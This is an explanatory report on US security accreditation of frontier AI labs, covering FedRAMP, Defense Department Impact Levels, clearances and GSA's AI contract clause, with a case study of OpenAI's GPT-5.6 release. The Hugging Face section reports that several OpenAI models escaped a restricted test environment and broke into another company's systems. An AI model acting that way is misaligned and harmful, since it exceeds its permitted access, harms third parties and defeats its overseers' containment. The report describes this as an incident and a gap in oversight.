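# Security accreditation of frontier AI models as a means of state control in the United States

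## How the US government approves commercial AI for sensitive work

Security accreditation is how US government officials decide whether a commercial product, the company that supplies it and the people who run it may handle sensitive or classified government information. Officials have applied it to defense contractors for decades and to cloud software since 2011. They now also apply it to frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Labs mostly sell these models as cloud services, so the model runs in a data center and the customer exchanges text with it over a network. An agency that uses one sends its documents to computers that someone else operates, and officials wrote most of the rules it must follow with email, storage and office software in mind.

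The government can withhold its approval from AI labs it does not own, which gives it some say in how a lab that wants government customers protects its systems, who has access to them, and which model version it supplies. (A model version is one trained model with fixed weights, the numbers that training produces. Labs sell many successive versions under one product name.) How much say the government has is hard to tell from the outside, partly because "approved for government use" can mean that officials have approved a cloud service, a deployment on a Defense Department network, a company, or a person. Different offices make these decisions under different rules, and a lab can hold one approval without the others.

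### Cloud services: FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, sets shared security requirements for the cloud services that federal agencies use, so that agencies do not each have to repeat the same review. Its current legal basis, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, is the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which Congress passed at the end of 2022. FedRAMP has three main levels, Low, Moderate and High, for increasingly sensitive data. In July 2026 it began to rename them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Low is now Class B, Moderate is Class C and High is Class D, with a new transitional Class A below them. A "FedRAMP authorization" is now called a "FedRAMP certification."

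FedRAMP makes the final decision, which suppliers can seek through two routes. The older route, Rev5, relies mainly on long written documents, and the supplier has usually needed an agency sponsor that has already approved the service for its own use. Finding that sponsor can take months or years, and the review can cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?*. In the newer route, FedRAMP 20x, the supplier applies directly and relies more on automated evidence. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. The 20x route is not yet a regular option for High. As of July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot 20x for High in late 2026 and formally open it in early 2027.

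Whichever route it takes, the supplier submits a package describing the service and how it meets each requirement. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) require the supplier to have checked the package within the previous seven days. At Low and above, an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes must also have examined the service within the previous three months.

Under Rev5 the requirements are security controls, which FedRAMP takes from a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* gives the totals as 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. (The lists in the 2026 rules come to one fewer at each level.) Many are mundane: visitor records, emergency lighting, backups. Some of those that appear only at High bear more directly on a frontier lab:

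- Developer screening. The people who develop the system must hold suitable access authorizations and pass any further background checks that the organization sets.
- Prevention of exfiltration. The supplier must stop information from leaving the system without permission, and must run tests in which somebody tries to get it out. Where the system holds a model's weights, they are part of what the supplier has to keep in.
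- Signed components. The system must refuse to install specified software unless it has a digital signature from an approved source.

NIST leaves each organization to decide what the extra screening in these controls consists of, how often to run the exfiltration tests and which components need a signature. FedRAMP used to specify many such details itself. Under the 2026 rules, it has removed most of its own values and expects suppliers to choose theirs, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*. So two labs could both hold a High certification and screen their developers quite differently.

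The review also does not cover most of what people usually mean by a safe AI model. Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP, told FedScoop that the process checks only whether protections for federal data are in place, not whether the software works as intended. The control lists include nothing about how a model was trained, how accurate it is or whether it refuses requests.

To keep its certification, a supplier must undergo an independent assessment every year and file a quarterly report that lists changes, incidents and the vulnerabilities it has decided to accept. It has 15 minutes to make a first report of the more serious incidents in a High service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. FedRAMP can revoke the certification of a supplier that falls behind, and is willing to do so over matters that look small. On July 7, 2026 it sent a test message to suppliers' security inboxes.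 Some did not answer, even after FedRAMP had looked up other contacts and asked their agency customers to help reach them. FedRAMP (2026) gave those suppliers until August 4 to produce a corrective plan, and set revocation for the following day.

### Authorization to operate: an official accepts the risk

Even after FedRAMP certifies a service, each agency needs an authorization to operate before using it. This is a named official's written decision to accept the security risk of running a system for a stated purpose. FedRAMP (2026) sets this requirement in its rules for agencies, which also require each agency to send in a copy of the signed letter. FedRAMP changed its vocabulary partly because too many people, inside and outside government, took a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk across the federal government.

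The official uses the evidence on controls to estimate roughly how large the risk is, then decides whether this agency should take it with this data and for this purpose. Signing means accepting that risk, not declaring the system secure. The official can sign despite remaining weaknesses, perhaps with extra safeguards to compensate, or decline even if the supplier has met every control, for example because the mission is too delicate or the agency does not want to depend on that supplier.

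Congress and the White House have narrowed this discretion somewhat. Agencies are supposed to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, and they may not demand further information or materials from a certified supplier unless the head of the agency or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. These rules limit what an official can ask for, but they do not oblige the official to accept the risk. An official can also rescind an authorization later, for example after reading something alarming in a quarterly report. FedRAMP asks agencies to warn the supplier if they are likely to do this, but the decision remains theirs.

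A frontier lab that meets the technical requirements will be considered for approval but can still be refused. The reason for a refusal can be hard to determine from outside, because an official may decline to sign the approval letter over doubts about the lab's security or about the lab itself.

### Defense Department networks: Impact Levels

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, assigns cloud services an Impact Level (IL) based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a breach would do. The table is based on DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), except for the last row.

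| Level | Data | Starting point for the review | Network and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified | FedRAMP Moderate | Internet; any customers |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus Defense Department requirements | Mostly government bodies and their contractors |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled unclassified data; unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High, plus Defense Department requirements | Federal government or Defense Department only |
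| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | FedRAMP High, plus Defense Department requirements and controls for classified data | Secret networks, on dedicated infrastructure |
| "IL7" | Above Secret | None in DISA's guide | Networks above Secret |

"Controlled unclassified" information is not secret, but a law or government policy requires or permits an agency to protect it. The numbering has gaps because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4 and did not renumber the rest, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. DISA has revised its guide since January 2025. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a page from a company that sells hosting on a pre-approved cloud, dates the newer edition to December 2025 and lists the same four levels.

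DISA's guide does not include IL7. It stops at Secret and leaves missions above that to other Defense Department policies, while the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds at the higher classifications. But the Pentagon used the term in May 2026, when it announced agreements with AI companies for its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)" networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems." Anyone can look up roughly what a supplier must show for IL6, but there is no matching public entry for IL7.

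Approval comes in two steps. DISA's authorizing official first grants a provisional authorization, which finds the service secure enough to host Defense Department data at a given level. Then the part of the department that wants to use the service, which DISA calls the mission owner, has its own official decide on an authorization to operate. At IL4 and above, some part of the department must sponsor the supplier before the process can begin. (At IL2 a FedRAMP certification at Moderate or High more or less settles the first step.)

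DISA reviews the FedRAMP package and an independent assessment of the department's additional controls. For IL4 and IL5, it also considers where the data centers are, who manages the infrastructure and whether those people are "U.S. persons," how the service's management systems connect to the supplier's corporate network, and whether the service would keep working if the department disconnected from the internet during a conflict. DISA says this list may be incomplete because its reviewers may notice other things during the review.

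A provisional authorization covers one specific service, not the company's other products. If a lab runs its model on another company's cloud, the lab's service inherits that cloud's compliance for the parts the cloud provider controls, but the service still needs its own approval. Outside the Defense Department, too, labs first reached many government users through companies that already had approval. According to FedScoop, OpenAI's models came through Microsoft's government cloud, and Anthropic worked with Amazon Web Services and Palantir. The arrangement saves a lab a great deal of work but makes it dependent on the cloud provider, because DISA can withdraw the lab's authorization if the underlying cloud loses its own.

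Provisional authorizations have expiration dates, according to Knox Systems, and at IL4 and above the supplier must pass an assessment every year to keep its authorization. DISA's official can revoke the authorization if the supplier loses its FedRAMP approval, neglects its security duties or breaks contract requirements. DISA describes revocation as "an extreme measure" and promises to work with the supplier first. A change of ownership also triggers a review, and the supplier must give six months' notice of the change, a demanding requirement for a young company that may want to sell itself quickly.

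Frontier models have already passed through this system. On August 31, 2026, the department announced that it had added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its internal AI portal at IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### Companies and people: clearances

At IL6 the government needs assurance about the supplier as well as its computers, and it gives two kinds of clearance.

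A facility clearance is a finding that a company may have access to classified information. The government clears the company, and the approval extends to the premises where the classified work happens. For Defense Department contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes the decision under a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. DCSA examines the company's ownership, its senior managers and its arrangements for protecting secrets. A company needs a contract that involves classified work before it can get a clearance. As a result, according to DISA, a supplier cannot hold an IL6 authorization before it wins a contract unless it already has a service in a cleared facility. The clearance lasts as long as the company needs it and meets its conditions, and DCSA can invalidate or revoke it if the company stops meeting them.

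A personnel clearance is a finding about one named person. DCSA investigates and decides most cases for defense contractors, while the intelligence agencies decide their own. The main authority is Executive Order 12968 (1995), together with government-wide guidelines on what should count against a person. Investigators look at factors such as foreign ties, debts, criminal record, drug use and honesty on the application form. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, and has been replacing that schedule with continuous record checks. An agency can suspend or revoke a clearance if it finds a problem. The holder can normally ask for reasons and appeal, but in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since mostly declined to review the merits of clearance decisions.

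Classified work requires a clearance for the company and for each engineer who handles classified data. An engineer with a clearance from a previous job cannot bring classified work into a company that lacks its own. The employer cannot overrule the government's decision about a person and can only assign somebody else. Below the classified levels, the requirement is weaker, and DISA checks a cloud supplier's policy on staff investigations and clearances as part of its reviews.

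### Four questions for each case

These approvals give officials several kinds of power over a lab, which are easy to confuse. The government may be able to require the lab to change something, block a change the lab wants to make, inspect the lab, or remove it from government work. Its powers can differ for security, personnel and model versions, so each area has to be assessed separately.

| Can the government... | Security | Personnel | Model versions |
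|---|---|---|---|
| require a change? | Make the lab add or repair a safeguard | Make the lab screen staff or reassign someone | Make the lab alter or retrain a model |
| block a change? | Stop the lab from altering an approved system | Stop the lab from giving someone access | Stop a new version from replacing an old one |
| inspect? | Examine the lab's own systems | Examine who has access, and their backgrounds | Examine weights, training or test results |
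| remove? | Withdraw approval from the lab's service | Bar a named person | Take one version out of use |

The general rules already let the government require security changes. In 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which sets security directives for civilian agencies, issued one on how quickly to fix vulnerabilities, and FedRAMP (2026) made it a condition of certification. The new rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities apply to every certified service from December 7, 2026. A service that isn't ready has until March 7, 2027 to comply under a corrective plan, or it loses its certification. Officials did not have to negotiate with each supplier, and a lab that dislikes such a rule can either comply or give up its certification. No comparable rule in FedRAMP's control lists or DISA's guide would let an official order a lab to retrain a model, although a contract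 might.

The government's power to block changes is less clear. DISA asks for 30 days' notice of any significant change, and it can revoke the authorization if the supplier makes an unapproved change that affects the system's risk. FedRAMP has moved toward giving suppliers more freedom. Under its 2026 rules, suppliers need not give notice of routine changes, and they report what FedRAMP calls "adaptive" changes within ten business days after finishing them. Only "transformative" changes, which bring substantial new security risks, require advance notice, starting 30 business days before the change, and even then the rule calls for notice rather than permission. Much therefore depends on which category a new model version falls into. A block would in any case apply only to the service that the government approved, so the lab could still sell the new version to everyone else.

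How far an inspection reaches depends on where officials draw the boundary of the system they are assessing. FedRAMP assesses a particular cloud service, but its official definitions count policies, procedures and employees among the resources that make up a service (FedRAMP, 2026). DISA similarly includes the supplier's organization and corporate network in the boundary it authorizes. An assessor could therefore have good reason to look at how a lab's staff log in, or who can reach the servers that run the model. It is much more doubtful whether the same assessor could look at the clusters on which the lab trains its next model, especially if the approved copy runs on another company's cloud.

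Removing a lab's accreditation looks easiest for the government, because an official only has to stop accepting the risk. An agency can also end a lab's contract, or exclude the lab through a procurement ban or a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency keep a supplier out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. These measures rest on other laws, and an agency can use them even if the lab's accreditation is in order. Export controls are also separate, and they can restrict a lab that has never sold anything to the government.

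## FedRAMP and new model versions: OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, 2026. Federal agencies that subscribed to ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for organizations, could use them one day later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. FedRAMP did not have to approve GPT-5.6 first because its certification covers the cloud service that supplies OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been certified at the Moderate level since April.

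In 2025, new AI products usually reached the government well after they reached other customers. Peter Guerra, an Oracle executive, told FedScoop that Oracle kept adding AI services to its commercial cloud, and each one then had to join FedRAMP's queue. OpenAI avoided that wait because FedRAMP had introduced a faster way to certify services and a rule that lets suppliers add models to a certified service without asking permission.

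### How OpenAI obtained its authorization

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI wanted a Moderate authorization but had not announced an agency sponsor. Officials at USAID, the foreign aid agency, had discussed sponsoring the company before the Trump administration effectively closed the agency. Anthropic had not announced a sponsor either. Its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, complained to FedScoop that submissions went into "an unknown black box."

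The 20x route needs no sponsor. On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP also began giving priority to conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions. A service had to:

- offer the account controls that large organizations expect, such as single sign-on and different permissions for different roles
- keep customers' data separate, so that nothing a model learned from a customer's data left that customer's environment without permission
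- show demand from at least five of the two dozen large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, or have a recommendation from the council of agency chief information officers
- be on sale through the purchasing schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

These are mostly conditions that a buyer would set. The second concerns the model, but only what happens to customers' data. A lab could meet all five without changing how it trains its models or guards their weights. A lab that met them got extra help from FedRAMP staff and could apply outside the normal submission window.

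ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, which FedRAMP updated on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to finish a Low authorization by early November, but the government shut down from October 1 to November 12. In its Marketplace, the public list of certified services, FedRAMP dates the service's certified status to January 9, 2026. That was presumably the Low authorization, because the first approvals in the Moderate pilot came only on March 6. (Nextgov/FCW puts the first certification of a government version of ChatGPT in January 2025, but FedScoop found none of the prominent generative AI startups in the Marketplace that spring.)

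Priority status also got OpenAI into the Moderate pilot. FedRAMP (2026) accepted submissions only from suppliers that had passed the earlier pilot, from prioritized AI services and from a few kinds of compliance tool. It received 14 qualifying submissions. OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorization on April 27, covering ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, through which an agency's own software can send requests to OpenAI's models. Agencies could immediately use GPT-5.5, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time.

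The speedup is easy to overstate. In late 2024 final authorizations took more than a year and sometimes almost two, according to FedRAMP (2025), and the program had authorized only a little more than 350 services in 13 years. GSA (2025) announced that it had cut the time to about five weeks, but this seems to cover only the last stage of the older route. FedRAMP (2025) gave "under five weeks" as its typical time for reviewing packages in the agency queue, which excludes the search for a sponsor and the months of preparation. For 20x, FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) reported that pilot participants had obtained authorizations in under two months. OpenAI took about four months from joining the priority list to its January certification, and nearly eight to its Moderate announcement, with a six-week shutdown in between.

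The cost is harder to compare. The older route could cost millions of dollars, but there is no official figure for 20x, and OpenAI gave no figure in its announcement. In January 2026 FedRAMP was still proposing to make suppliers report what they spend on assessors, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*.

By November 22, 2026, FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, 37 of them through 20x. OpenAI's certification was still marked as a pilot. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the first company to get a full certification at the same level, Class C, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026).

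### Which changes need permission

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets the current rules for "significant" changes to a certified service, meaning those likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy. The supplier classifies each change itself, asking first whether it would move the service to a different certification class, then whether it is routine, and then whether it is transformative. Any remaining change is classified as "adaptive."

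| Type of change | FedRAMP's examples | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Change of class | Moving the whole service from Moderate to High | Undergo a new assessment |
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches; adding capacity | Nothing beyond keeping records; no formal notice |
| Transformative | Replacing the underlying cloud; an AI capability that uses federal data in a new way, such as training on it | Notify customers at least 30 business days before starting and again at least 10 before, then after finishing and after checking the result |
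| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service "without exposing federal customer data to new services" | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |

FedRAMP does not normally require prior approval for any of the three kinds of change below a change of class. Even for a transformative change, it only recommends that the supplier use an outside assessor, and only for decisions that need human judgment. In an emergency, the supplier can make the change first and send the paperwork later. FedRAMP can demand advance approval only if it has made this a condition of a formal corrective action plan or some other agreement with the supplier.

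A new model version is therefore usually an adaptive change. OpenAI probably treated GPT-5.6 as one, though this is an inference. It said in April that it would expand the service through change notifications. A transformative change would also have required it to warn agencies by late May, but it did not show the models even to selected partners until late June. As an adaptive change, GPT-5.6 required a notice by about July 24. An agency's security official could have learned of the new models from that notice, two weeks after staff had started using them.

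The notice must include a security impact analysis, a summary of any new risks, and the name of the person at the supplier who approved the change.

Until recently, the government had the power to say no. Under the older process, set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, adding models to an approved AI service was also an adaptive change, in exactly the same words. But the supplier first had to meet the agency's authorizing official and engage an assessor, who wrote a test plan. The official approved the request and the plan before the supplier could make the change. Afterwards the assessor tested the result, and if the official was not satisfied, the supplier had to fix the problem or go back to the previous version. (Officials could agree to a lighter procedure for small changes.)

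FedRAMP gave up this power deliberately. In a 2024 memo, the White House budget office had told it to develop processes that do not require advance government approval. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that suppliers would no longer need permission to improve their services. It said the old requirement had been one of the largest incentives for building separate government versions of cloud products. The new process was optional for services on the older route, but FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* made it mandatory in the Moderate pilot that OpenAI joined.

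There is a good case for the change, because agencies that have to approve every update get old software, and sometimes a separate product that the supplier maintains less carefully than its main one. Labs replace their models every few months, so an approval could easily arrive after the version it covers is out of date.

But FedRAMP designed its categories around where data goes and how a service is protected, and a model can change a great deal without affecting either. If a new version is much better at breaking into computers, or more inclined to go beyond its instructions, it still looks like an adaptive change as long as OpenAI runs it on the same servers with the same access to federal data. OpenAI is supposed to consider whether a change brings significant new security risks, and might decide that this one does. But FedRAMP's examples give it no particular reason to, and no official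 has to agree with its decision before it deploys the model. FedRAMP instead expects agency officials to allow for the risk of such changes when they first authorize the service.

An agency that dislikes a new version can tell its staff not to use it or withdraw its authorization for the service, but it may not be able to keep the old version. OpenAI's customer help page, *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, states that the latest model family is generally available through the company's government API and that "legacy models" are not. It does not explain how soon a model becomes legacy, so an agency that had spent months testing one version could have to start again. By contrast, OpenAI requires government users of its command-line coding tool to install one exact version, v0.143.0-alpha.38.

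FedRAMP seems to affect the features around the model more than the model itself. Agencies got the new model in a day but were still waiting for features that other customers had. As of October 2026, ChatGPT for FedRAMP supported only its chat mode and searched OpenAI's stored copy of the web, not live pages. Government requests to the API had to go through a separate address. OpenAI describes these restrictions as part of staying compliant, and they fit the change rules, under which sending federal data to a new service is more serious than processing it with a new model.

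Contracts can impose duties that FedRAMP does not, such as reporting model changes. GSA issued a contract clause for AI around the end of September 2026, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

### Whose security FedRAMP examines

OpenAI sought certification for a service it runs itself. A lab can also put its models inside an already approved cloud, or run its own software on an approved hosting platform.

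| Route | Approval | Who runs the service | Main subject of the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own authorization | OpenAI, FedRAMP Moderate, April 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's government service and whatever could affect the data in it |
| Inside an approved cloud | OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock, FedRAMP High and IL4/5, June 2026 | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | AWS |
| On a hosting platform | Cohere through Second Front, FedRAMP High, May 2026 | Cohere, on Second Front's platform | Second Front's platform, whose safeguards Cohere inherits |

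FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the assessment of a lab's own service to cover everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The supplier lists what falls within this scope. The rule does not mention training clusters or model weights, so how it applies to them is a matter of interpretation.

The servers that run GPT-5.6 for agencies, and the copy of the weights on them, are clearly inside the FedRAMP boundary. A cluster where OpenAI trains its next model is probably outside, because OpenAI promises not to train on government customers' data, so that data should never reach the cluster. A spare copy of the weights in a research system is probably outside too. Somebody who stole it would have a very valuable model but none of the agency documents that FedRAMP exists to protect.

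The best argument for looking further is the integrity of the weights. If an intruder altered them before OpenAI moved them into the government service, agencies could get corrupted results. An assessor would therefore have a reason to ask where new weights come from and who can change them on the way. That might take the assessor a little way into the lab's research systems, but checking one delivery path is much narrower than reviewing how the lab protects all its models.

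When a lab's models run inside another company's cloud, officials have even less reason to look at the lab. On June 25, 2026, AWS announced in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that these models had FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval on Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. The approval is for AWS's service with the models in it, not for the models themselves. AWS advertises "zero operator access" for the system that runs them, which means roughly that its own staff cannot see what customers send. This safeguards the agencies' data but has no bearing on how OpenAI protects the original weights.

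OpenAI's models thus reached a higher level through AWS than through OpenAI. *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, lists OpenAI's own government products only at Low and Moderate. Agencies could also use OpenAI's models at IL5 on AWS two months before the Defense Department added ChatGPT to its AI portal at that level. A lab can therefore get its models approved for more sensitive data through a cloud provider, without officials examining the lab as closely. This would largely undermine any effort by officials to use higher accreditation levels to improve a lab's own security.

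The hosting-platform route lies in between. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, runs its service on Second Front's Game Warden platform. According to a Second Front press release (2026), Cohere inherited the platform's FedRAMP safeguards, needed no government sponsor and appeared in the listings in under 90 days. The release describes Cohere as the first independent language model company to reach FedRAMP High "on its own terms." That description is generous, because much of the approval rests on Second Front's safeguards. Cohere is still responsible for the software it adds, but nothing in the release suggests that anyone examined its training systems.

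Both indirect routes also depend on FedRAMP having judged the host correctly, and it does not always have good grounds for its decisions. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, reported that FedRAMP approved a major Microsoft cloud product even though FedRAMP's reviewers could not vouch for its security. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. A lab that inherits a host's safeguards also inherits any weaknesses in them that the reviewers missed or accepted.

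### FedRAMP's response to the Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sol, the most advanced GPT-5.6 model, had been available to agencies for eleven days.

FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, spoke at a conference in Washington two days later. He told companies that say they cannot fix a known, exposed vulnerability within days, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." He was criticizing slow patching across the software industry, including by AI developers, and cited the incident as evidence that attacks now move too fast for human security teams to handle alone. Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) explains that FedRAMP already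 expects suppliers to start reducing the risk from the worst vulnerabilities within two or four days. Suppliers on the 20x route must also check the state of their machines at least every three days.

Waterman announced no enforcement action, and there is no public sign that FedRAMP reviewed OpenAI's certification or anyone else's because of the incident. FedRAMP's log of announcements has no entry about such a review up to December 3. FedRAMP had added a public "In Remediation" label to the Marketplace on July 17, but on November 22 OpenAI's service was still listed as certified, without that label. A private review is possible. After the July test of suppliers' security inboxes, for example, FedRAMP promised not to name suppliers that failed if they sent in a corrective plan on time.

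Agencies kept adopting the models. The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys OpenAI's products through a GSA discount program called OneGov, got GPT-5.6 in late July. All its staff could use several of the models, including Sol.

FedRAMP could in principle have used a corrective action plan to make OpenAI seek approval before giving agencies another model, but it is not obvious that OpenAI had broken a FedRAMP rule that would justify such a plan. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the incident began in a test environment and involved its research infrastructure. A FedRAMP assessment covers those systems only if they are likely to affect federal customers' data, and OpenAI decides, at least initially, whether to include them.

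## The General Services Administration's draft contract clause for AI

FedRAMP does not cover a model's training, accuracy or refusals, but an agency can set requirements for them in a contract. In March 2026 GSA, which also negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, proposed a standard clause for this purpose, GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA rewrote it in June and again in September. The September version is no longer a draft, and since October 19 GSA's contracting officers have had to include it in new solicitations for AI.

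### The March draft

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, released on March 6, 2026, would have covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities," a term it did not define. It would have overridden the terms of service of the seller and of any other company whose AI the seller supplied, so a reseller would have been responsible for a lab that had never signed a government contract.

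Several provisions went well beyond anything in FedRAMP:

- Permitted uses. The government could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose," and the system was not to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies."
- Origin. Contractors could use only "American AI Systems," with no components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled.
- Data. The government owned whatever its staff put into the system and whatever came out. The supplier could not train models on this data or use it to guide business decisions, and its employees could look at it only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident.
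- Political neutrality. The supplier had to make "commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and nonpartisan and, on request, to carry out the White House budget office's directives on AI.
- Testing. Agencies could run their own benchmarks on the live system at any time, keep the tests secret, and suspend use of the system until the supplier had dealt with any performance problems.

The permitted-uses provision resembles the Defense Department's all-lawful-uses term, which lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose regardless of the supplier's usage policy. The government had just fallen out with Anthropic over that term. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies had recently been ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology.

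However, GSA's draft stated that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A lab can make a model refuse requests by training it to or by adding separate filters. The draft would probably have forced a lab to switch off a filter that enforced the lab's usage policy, but a model trained to refuse could have continued to do so.

The draft added less on security and personnel. It gave suppliers 72 hours to report an incident, while FedRAMP at the time required a report within one hour, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). FedRAMP's procedures applied wherever the two conflicted, so the deadline would have made little difference to a certified lab. The draft limited what data a supplier's staff could see but did not require the supplier to screen those staff.

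### What GSA changed in June

GSA had planned to add the clause that spring to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of long-term contracts from which agencies order commercial products. It postponed the addition after companies asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

The ban on foreign components was especially hard to defend. CGP (2026), a coalition of companies that sell to the government, pointed out that even American AI companies employ developers overseas, train on data from other countries and build on open-source code written around the world. It was also unclear what made a system American, and Crowell & Moring could not tell whether compiling the code in the United States was enough.

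GSA published the second draft on June 17. The table sets both drafts beside the clause now in force. It draws on Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) for the June draft. For the current clause it uses Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.)

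| | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for "AI capabilities" | Those where an LLM processes government data, unless the LLM is incidental or part of a common product such as a word processor | Those where the government is buying an LLM, or a product with an LLM as a material feature, including document tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed | Foreign-control limits remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
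| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles," naming diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma | The principles stay, without that example | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Other suppliers | Contractor answers for them | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Terms apply to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the supplier deals with performance problems | The same | At any time |
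| Shutdown costs if the government terminates for cause | Contractor pays, with no cap | Capped, and due only if the contractor fails to fix the problem after written notice | Capped at 25% of the order |

The June draft also dropped the license to use the model for any lawful purpose. The government could instead use the model only for the work in the contract, and only with the features the supplier sold commercially. Commercial models normally refuse some requests, so this probably left a lab's usage policy in place for civilian agencies.

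GSA also stated in June that contractors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. The contract therefore lets officials test how a model behaves but not demand access to its internals. Models that a supplier customizes for an agency are a partial exception. The March draft gave the government ownership of them, and under the current clause the contractor must delete their weights when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise.

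GSA had a more serious reason for the foreign-control rules than buying American. In June, it asked commenters whether the draft addressed the risk that someone could covertly change a foreign-controlled model, and so affect agencies' data or decisions, while the contractor stayed the same. FedRAMP's change rules would be a weak defense against this because suppliers classify their own changes.

### The version now in force

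GSA issued the current clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published regulations for a group of contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains how these work. Contracting officers may use the new language immediately and must use it in solicitations from the effective date. They may also add it to existing contracts if the contractor gets something in return. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations, and GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. The clause is therefore binding, but GSA can change it fairly easily.

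Wiley reported that GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on November 6, 2026. In the spring, GSA had planned to give Schedule sellers 60 days to accept the change. If GSA kept to both plans, sellers have until early January 2027 to accept it.

Some of the September changes responded to complaints from companies that make models. In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms worried that the June draft would shut out open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers publish their weights for anyone to download and may not know that a contractor is using them. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews told GSA, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."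 GSA largely accepted this by limiting the clause to subcontractors that handle government data. But it exempted models from the passed-down rules on foreign control only if their code and training data are public as well as their weights, and the developers of many popular open-weight models publish only the weights.

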